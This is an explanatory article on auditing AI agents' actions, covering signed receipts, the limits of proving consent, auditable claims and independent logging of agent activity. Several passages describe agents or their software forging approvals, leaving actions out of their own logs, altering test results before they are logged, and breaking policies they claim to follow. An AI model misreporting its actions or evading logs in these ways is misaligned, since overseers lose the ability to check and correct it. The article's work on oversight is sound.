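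For Acme, the user couldn't name the account in advance because the number was in an email the agent hadn't read. Nelson allows the agent to pause and request a *micro-receipt* for one action outside the original limits. The user would sign this second receipt for the account number, and it would refer to the first.

The hash of the instructions helps show what the operator promised. It is weaker evidence of what the operator did, because the operator usually runs the software that checks the hash. A dishonest operator could give the old instructions to the checker and new ones to the model. The first version of Nelson's draft, from April 2026, claimed to remove the operator "as a trusted third party", but version 10 claims only to reduce reliance on the operator.

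Nelson's protocol is an Internet-Draft, not an internet standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Version 10 is dated 13 June 2026, expires on 15 December 2026 and is intended to be informational. In *Individual Submission*, a message to an IETF working group on transparency logs, Nelson describes the draft as his own proposal and asks for feedback. The IETF's rules allow others to cite Internet-Drafts only as work in progress.

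### What a hash gives away

A receipt that outsiders can check may also reveal the user's finances. Hashing the account number hides it from a casual reader. The hash can't be reversed, but someone can hash every possible account number and look for a match. A ten-digit number has only $10^{10}$ possibilities, so a computer trying a billion a second will find it within ten seconds. Someone who has the account numbers of the user's eight suppliers needs at most eight attempts.

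The card's hash has the same weakness. If the card's wording is public, a guesser only has to try different accounts and amounts. The receipt's nonce doesn't help if anyone can read it, because the guesser can include it in every attempt.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers. Without the secret key, a guesser can't compute the hash of a candidate account. But an auditor needs the key to check a receipt, and can then test guesses against every other receipt that uses it. A separate random value $r$ for each receipt avoids this:

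$$c = H(r \,\|\, v).$$

The receipt contains $c$, while the gateway keeps $r$ and the account number $v$ in its private store. To settle a dispute about one payment, the gateway reveals that payment's $r$ and $v$. If $r$ has 128 random bits, someone trying a billion values a second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try every value for a single candidate account.

Confidential receipts also hide the hashes. Sello encrypts the body of each receipt with the user's public key. The agent's access token contains this key, and the issuer has signed the token, so the agent can't substitute another key. Readers of the public log can't see the hash of the payment request, so they can't use it to test guesses about the request.

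The log still shows which service signed each receipt, and a hash of the access token that the user needs to find their receipts. It could therefore reveal that an agent used a particular bank 14 times with the same token. Figuera requires tokens to have at least 128 bits of randomness so that nobody can guess them. Anyone who already has the token, including the agent, can find all the receipts linked to it but can't read them. The user can't read them either if they lose their private key.

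## What a receipt can prove about consent

Suppose the user disputes the Acme payment, saying they never agreed to pay the account ending in 7731, and the company that runs the agent produces a receipt with a valid signature over that account number. The user and the company could both be telling the truth, because "the user consented" combines four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
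| --- | --- | --- |
| A particular key signed the approval | The signed message, the signature and the public key | Someone else may have used the key |
| The account holder approved | A record of who registered the key, and of the fingerprint or PIN check that unlocked it | The screen may have shown a different account |
| The approver saw this value | The stored card, its hash, and evidence that the phone displayed that card | The approver may not have read it |
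| The approver understood the payment and meant to make it | Evidence of what the approver knew and checked | No known record settles this |

Non-repudiation means that a party can't credibly deny having authorised or performed an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes *key-holder non-repudiation*, which proves that a particular key signed, from *intent non-repudiation*, which would also prove that a person understood and intended the specific effect. Existing systems reliably achieve the first, but nobody knows how to achieve the second.

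The choices a model makes between the user's instruction and the final call leave no cryptographic trace. Suppose the user signs the instruction "pay this morning's invoice from Acme", and the agent passes the job to a bookkeeping agent, which passes it to a payment agent. In one protocol the review describes, each agent signs its own step, so anyone can later check how authority moved from the user to the payment agent. But the account number enters only after the user has signed.

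The review argues that more cryptography can't close this gap. It suggests asking a person about consequential actions, or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction. A formal proof wouldn't help with a new supplier, because nobody could derive 7731 from a user instruction that doesn't mention an account number. Asking the user is better, since the receipt can then name the account.

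An approval is also some evidence that the approver judged the request correctly, and that evidence is stronger when the approver used one of the better screens that Hossain and colleagues tested. A receipt that identifies the screen can therefore help an auditor decide how much weight to give an approval, though it can't show what the approver was thinking.

### Fixing the claim before reading the records

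Companies make broad claims about consent, such as "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this without knowing which emails it covers, what counts as approval, and where to look. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim *auditable* when it specifies four things in advance:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
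- the rule for reaching a verdict from those records.

The claim "Our agent is safe" doesn't specify the criteria, the evidence or who can write the records. Zhao adapts a method from professional auditing, where an auditor asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The auditor also needs to know who wrote a record and who could have changed it to decide how far to trust it.

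An earlier framework, *Auditable Agents* (2026), judges one action at a time. Its verdict identifies the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record from tampering. It has no place for what an approver meant. Zhao extends the framework to claims about many actions, with three possible verdicts:

- *Contradicted.* The records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the violation is a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
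- *Supported.* The evidence shows that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and every action complied.
- *Undecidable.* The records establish neither, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

For the invoice agent, the company might claim that "the user approves every new payee". An auditor could check a more specific claim, that under version 14 of the payments policy, every October payment to a first-time payee had an earlier approval from the user's registered phone for that exact account and amount. The auditor would need the phone's signed approvals and the bank's list of payments, as well as the agent's own log.

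### One claim about email, with five sets of evidence

Zhao invents a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a policy called P-7.

P-7 requires each of these emails to have a *grant*, a permission that a signed-in person approved before the email went out. The grant must specify the recipient and the hash of the attachment. An *authorisation server*, a service separate from the agent, issues and logs the grants. The auditor also has the agent's log and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

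| State | Evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration contains no record of emails |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server logged a person's approval four seconds before delivery | This email complied, but the claim needs the same for every other email |
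| C | For another email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For a third email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies and contains three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

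The user may well have wanted to send the email in state C. The verdict means only that the email lacked the grant that P-7 required. The person who approved the grant in state B may have done so without reading it. Whether an action was authorised therefore doesn't show whether anyone intended or understood it.

In state D, the missing grant might have been in the lost log, so the auditor can't conclude that the email broke the policy. Zhao treats the loss as a separate record-keeping failure. Even so, a company with poor records is harder to contradict than one with good records, which gives companies a reason to keep poor records. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. The user and the company could agree beforehand that a missing record counts against the company.

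The agent might have sent the extra email in state E without going through its logging code, the log might have dropped the entry, or a person might have sent it from the same account. The gateway could settle this in future by recording which program sent each email.

The case is a teaching example, and Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

### A click in the agent's own window

State C depends on treating a grant as better evidence than a confirmation in the chat window. The agent's software records the confirmation, so a compromised agent could record one that nobody gave. Even an accurate record shows only that somebody clicked a button while the user was signed in.

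An authorisation server is outside the agent's control. Usually, the user signs in on the server's page in their browser and approves the requested access. The server then gives the agent a code to exchange for an access token. The agent never handles the user's password or passkey, so it can't approve its own request.

The IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* makes the same distinction. A working group adopted this Internet-Draft and has since replaced it with a draft called AIMS. Section 10.7 (IETF, 2026) states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", a passage Zhao also quotes from AIMS. Confirmations must be tied to a grant that someone else can verify. After the user clicks to confirm, the agent should therefore ask the authorisation server for approval, and the server can send a notification to the user's phone. These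 are requirements for software that implements the draft, so they create no legal duty.

A grant can still be too broad to settle a dispute, for example when it covers a whole tool. Zhao points out that the minimum audit record in AIMS includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient. P-7 fills this gap for email by requiring the recipient and the attachment's hash.

The draft also says that approvals in the middle of a task may need more design work. An agent's question about a new supplier's account number would be one of these approvals.

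### Why some records can never support a claim

Zhao proves that no way of reading the same records can make up for the evidence missing in these cases. The proofs are based on a model in which the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It can leave actions out but never records an action it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't change or forge their records.

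A *world* is one possible history of the period, including its records. Let $R(w)$ be the records that an auditor's rule reads in world $w$, and let $V$ be the verdict the rule gives. The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose the claim is true in $w_1$ and false in $w_2$. The *same-records lemma* says that for any sound rule,

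$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) \implies V(R(w_1)) = V(R(w_2)) = \text{undecidable}.$$

The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so it must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$, which leaves only "undecidable".

Three corollaries follow, each describing evidence that an auditor can't do without.

*Coverage.* Suppose that, whatever happened, the agent could also have taken an action that breaks the policy without changing the independent records. Then no sound rule ever returns "supported". If the claim is already false, that verdict would be wrong. If the claim is true, the agent could also have made a payment that nobody approved and that the company left out of its log. The claim would then be false, but the auditor would read the same records, so by the lemma a sound rule cannot return "supported" in this case either.

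*Authorisation.* Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action with its exact details, but the independent records contain no such approval for some action. Again, no sound rule returns "supported". Even if the claim is true, a history in which nobody approved that action could produce the same records, including the same confirmation in the agent's log, so the lemma applies. This also covers an independent record that leaves out a detail, such as a grant to pay Acme that doesn't name the account.

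*Completeness.* In the situation the coverage corollary describes, signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the company's own entries can't justify "supported" either. A payment that was never logged doesn't change any entries, so every check still passes.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in practice. A hash chain that agent software kept over its own log flagged none of 28 deliberately falsified runs, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

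Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the records show one action that needed a grant, and a complete grant log contains none that covers it, the claim is false in every possible history that fits those records. This assumes that the audited party never invents an action. Half of the runs in the *Hearsay* test contained an invented sentence, so software can add false entries, and a contradiction based only on the agent's log would be less certain. The corollaries would still hold, because allowing invented entries only adds possible histories, which makes a claim harder to support.

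A receipt also can't prove understanding, by the same argument as in the lemma. In one history, the user compares 7731 with the number in a signed contract before approving, and in another, the user approves without looking. The phone produces the same signature and the gateway writes the same receipt in both, so a rule that reads only the receipt can't distinguish them, however good the cryptography is.

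If the phone company logged a call to Acme just before the approval, the user probably checked something. But the log wouldn't record what they asked or concluded, and Zhao lists the approver's understanding among the things that even a complete set of records can't establish.

An auditor can't fill the gap by rerunning the agent either, because a model's outputs can't be reproduced exactly, as Keita and Homan note.

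### Who could witness a crossing

A payment passes through a bank and an email through a mail gateway, so someone outside the company has seen each one. When text from Acme's email enters the privileged prompt, nothing outside the agent's software has to change. If only the company logs these crossings, the coverage corollary means no auditor can support the claim that every crossing had permission.

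The company that hosts the model is the best candidate for an independent writer, because every prompt has to reach it. The outside log in *Hearsay* works at the same point, copying every request from the agent's software to the model and every reply. It also records which processes start and which files change. For 84 of the runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and each matched the outside log byte for byte. Someone who controlled the outside log could rewrite it, but not the provider's copies.

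A second record is useful even if nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. It rejects replies that contain several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. In a separate test, panels of three people flagged 37% of the records with small, deliberate changes and 10% of the unaltered ones.

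The possible witness depends on the kind of crossing:

| Crossing | Possible independent writer | What that record would show | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The email's text enters the privileged prompt | The model provider | The exact words and the time | Where the words came from, and whether anyone permitted them |
| The program replaces a handle with the account number at the payment tool | The bank | The account and the amount | Where the number came from, and whether anyone approved it |
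| A yes-or-no answer about the email reaches the planner | The model provider | The answer | Whether the email supports that answer |
| The email's total determines which branch of a program runs | Usually nobody | At most, the later effects of that branch | The comparison itself |

Coverage requires every call to the privileged model to pass through the independent writer. Dai and colleagues enforced this for the 84 runs by blocking every network route except the one through their logging program. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it has no outside provider, so someone else would have to control the logging program. Otherwise the company could change both records.

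An auditor could also use the provider's copies to check the main claim of a design based on handles, that no untrusted text enters the privileged prompt. The auditor could compare the privileged prompts with the original email, which the mail provider has. Finding the email's words in even one prompt would contradict the claim. Supporting the claim would be harder, since the auditor would need every prompt and might not recognise a paraphrase.

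The provider's copy is not enough to prove authorisation, because it contains the words that entered the prompt but no evidence that anyone allowed them in. The permission has to pass the general check for a crossing and come from a party the company doesn't control. A signature from the user's phone would work if the user had seen the text through trusted rendering.

The auditor can then compare the two sets of records in both directions. If text in a prompt has no matching permission, it is an unapproved crossing. A permission with no matching text may be harmless, or it may mean the provider's records are incomplete.

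A false value can still reach both the model and the log. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues used a program that changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log of model calls, so that log contained the false result. A separate log of processes recorded how the test really ended, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to alter. In the invoice example, the agent's software could change 7731 to 2290 before the model read it, and the model provider's copy would accurately contain 2290. An auditor would need the mail provider's copy of the email to notice the change.

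These copies may contain a lot of private correspondence. Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the verdict depends on, and limiting who can access them and how long they are stored. The mail comparison needs the full text, so a company might run that comparison only in disputes.

### Records that give a reason

Kadaboina (2026) is more optimistic about what a record can prove. *Anumati* concerns an agent that accepts another service's terms on its user's behalf. A *proof of acceptance* shows that someone agreed to a document at a certain time. A *proof of adherence* records, for each action, the clause the agent considered, its decision, and its reasoning. Kadaboina argues that these records prove compliance as well as agreement.

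The idea came from software Kadaboina had built at a consumer technology company, which recorded exactly which version of the terms each user accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records showed what users had accepted but not whether they had understood it. An agent, unlike most people, can check every clause before every action.

In the proposed protocol, the agent must respond to every clause of a policy, marking whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. It must consent again if the policy, its user, or its own model or tools change. In a demonstration, a data service prohibited combining records to profile customers' behaviour. The calling agent rejected its own request for behavioural profiling, citing the clause, and then made a permitted request for statistical analysis.

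A record with the text "Policy 14 requires phone approval for new payees, and approval 52 covers account 7731" would be useful to Acme because an auditor could check both statements against other records. If the record were only "Payment approved", the auditor would have almost nothing to check.

But the record proves that the agent wrote a reason, not that the reason was true or that the agent acted on it. Kadaboina acknowledges that the protocol assumes good faith, because an agent could mark a prohibition as understood and then break it. The same-records lemma applies here, since an honest agent and one that requests "statistical analysis" but uses the results to profile customers would leave the same record. Kadaboina also model-checked nine properties of the protocol within set limits, including that no request runs without an earlier decision to permit it. These properties concern the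 order of the records, not whether the reasons are true.

A stricter mode adds a second writer by letting the service evaluate each request before it runs. This is an improvement because the agent can no longer approve its own requests. However, the service still relies on the purpose the agent declares, and it can't detect whether the agent later stores the results too long or passes them on.

A written reason can also make a false record more convincing. In 14 of the *Hearsay* runs, the agent's software added a sentence that the model had not produced. When Dai and colleagues asked a model what had happened in each run, it always quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report. When they asked directly whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14 records, so the wording of the auditor's question matters.

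Kadaboina argues more convincingly that these records make bad faith easier to establish. If an agent cites a prohibition and an independent record shows that it then broke the rule, no one can plausibly claim that it missed the clause. Reasons are therefore more useful for contradicting a claim than for supporting one. They are most reliable when trusted code derives them from fixed rules, as in the logged proofs that Vaughan and colleagues proposed. In either case, they explain the software's decision but are not evidence of what the user understood.

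### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act will soon require some of these records, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to monitor the system, intervene and stop it. According to Zhao, they must also be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

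An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Articles 12 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Kadaboina gives the earlier date of 2 August 2026.

Many agents will fall outside these rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists healthcare, employment, education and critical infrastructure among the fields where an agent may count as high-risk. Even in those fields, Article 6(3) exempts systems that only perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence a decision, unless they profile people. An agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

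For agents that do qualify, the Act sets outcomes and leaves the design to the provider. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore keep the log Article 12 requires and still be unable to show that a user approved a particular payment. Article 14 addresses understanding more directly, but a log of confirmations is not evidence that overseers understood the system's limitations or resisted automation bias. Tests of how often overseers catch planted errors would be better evidence.
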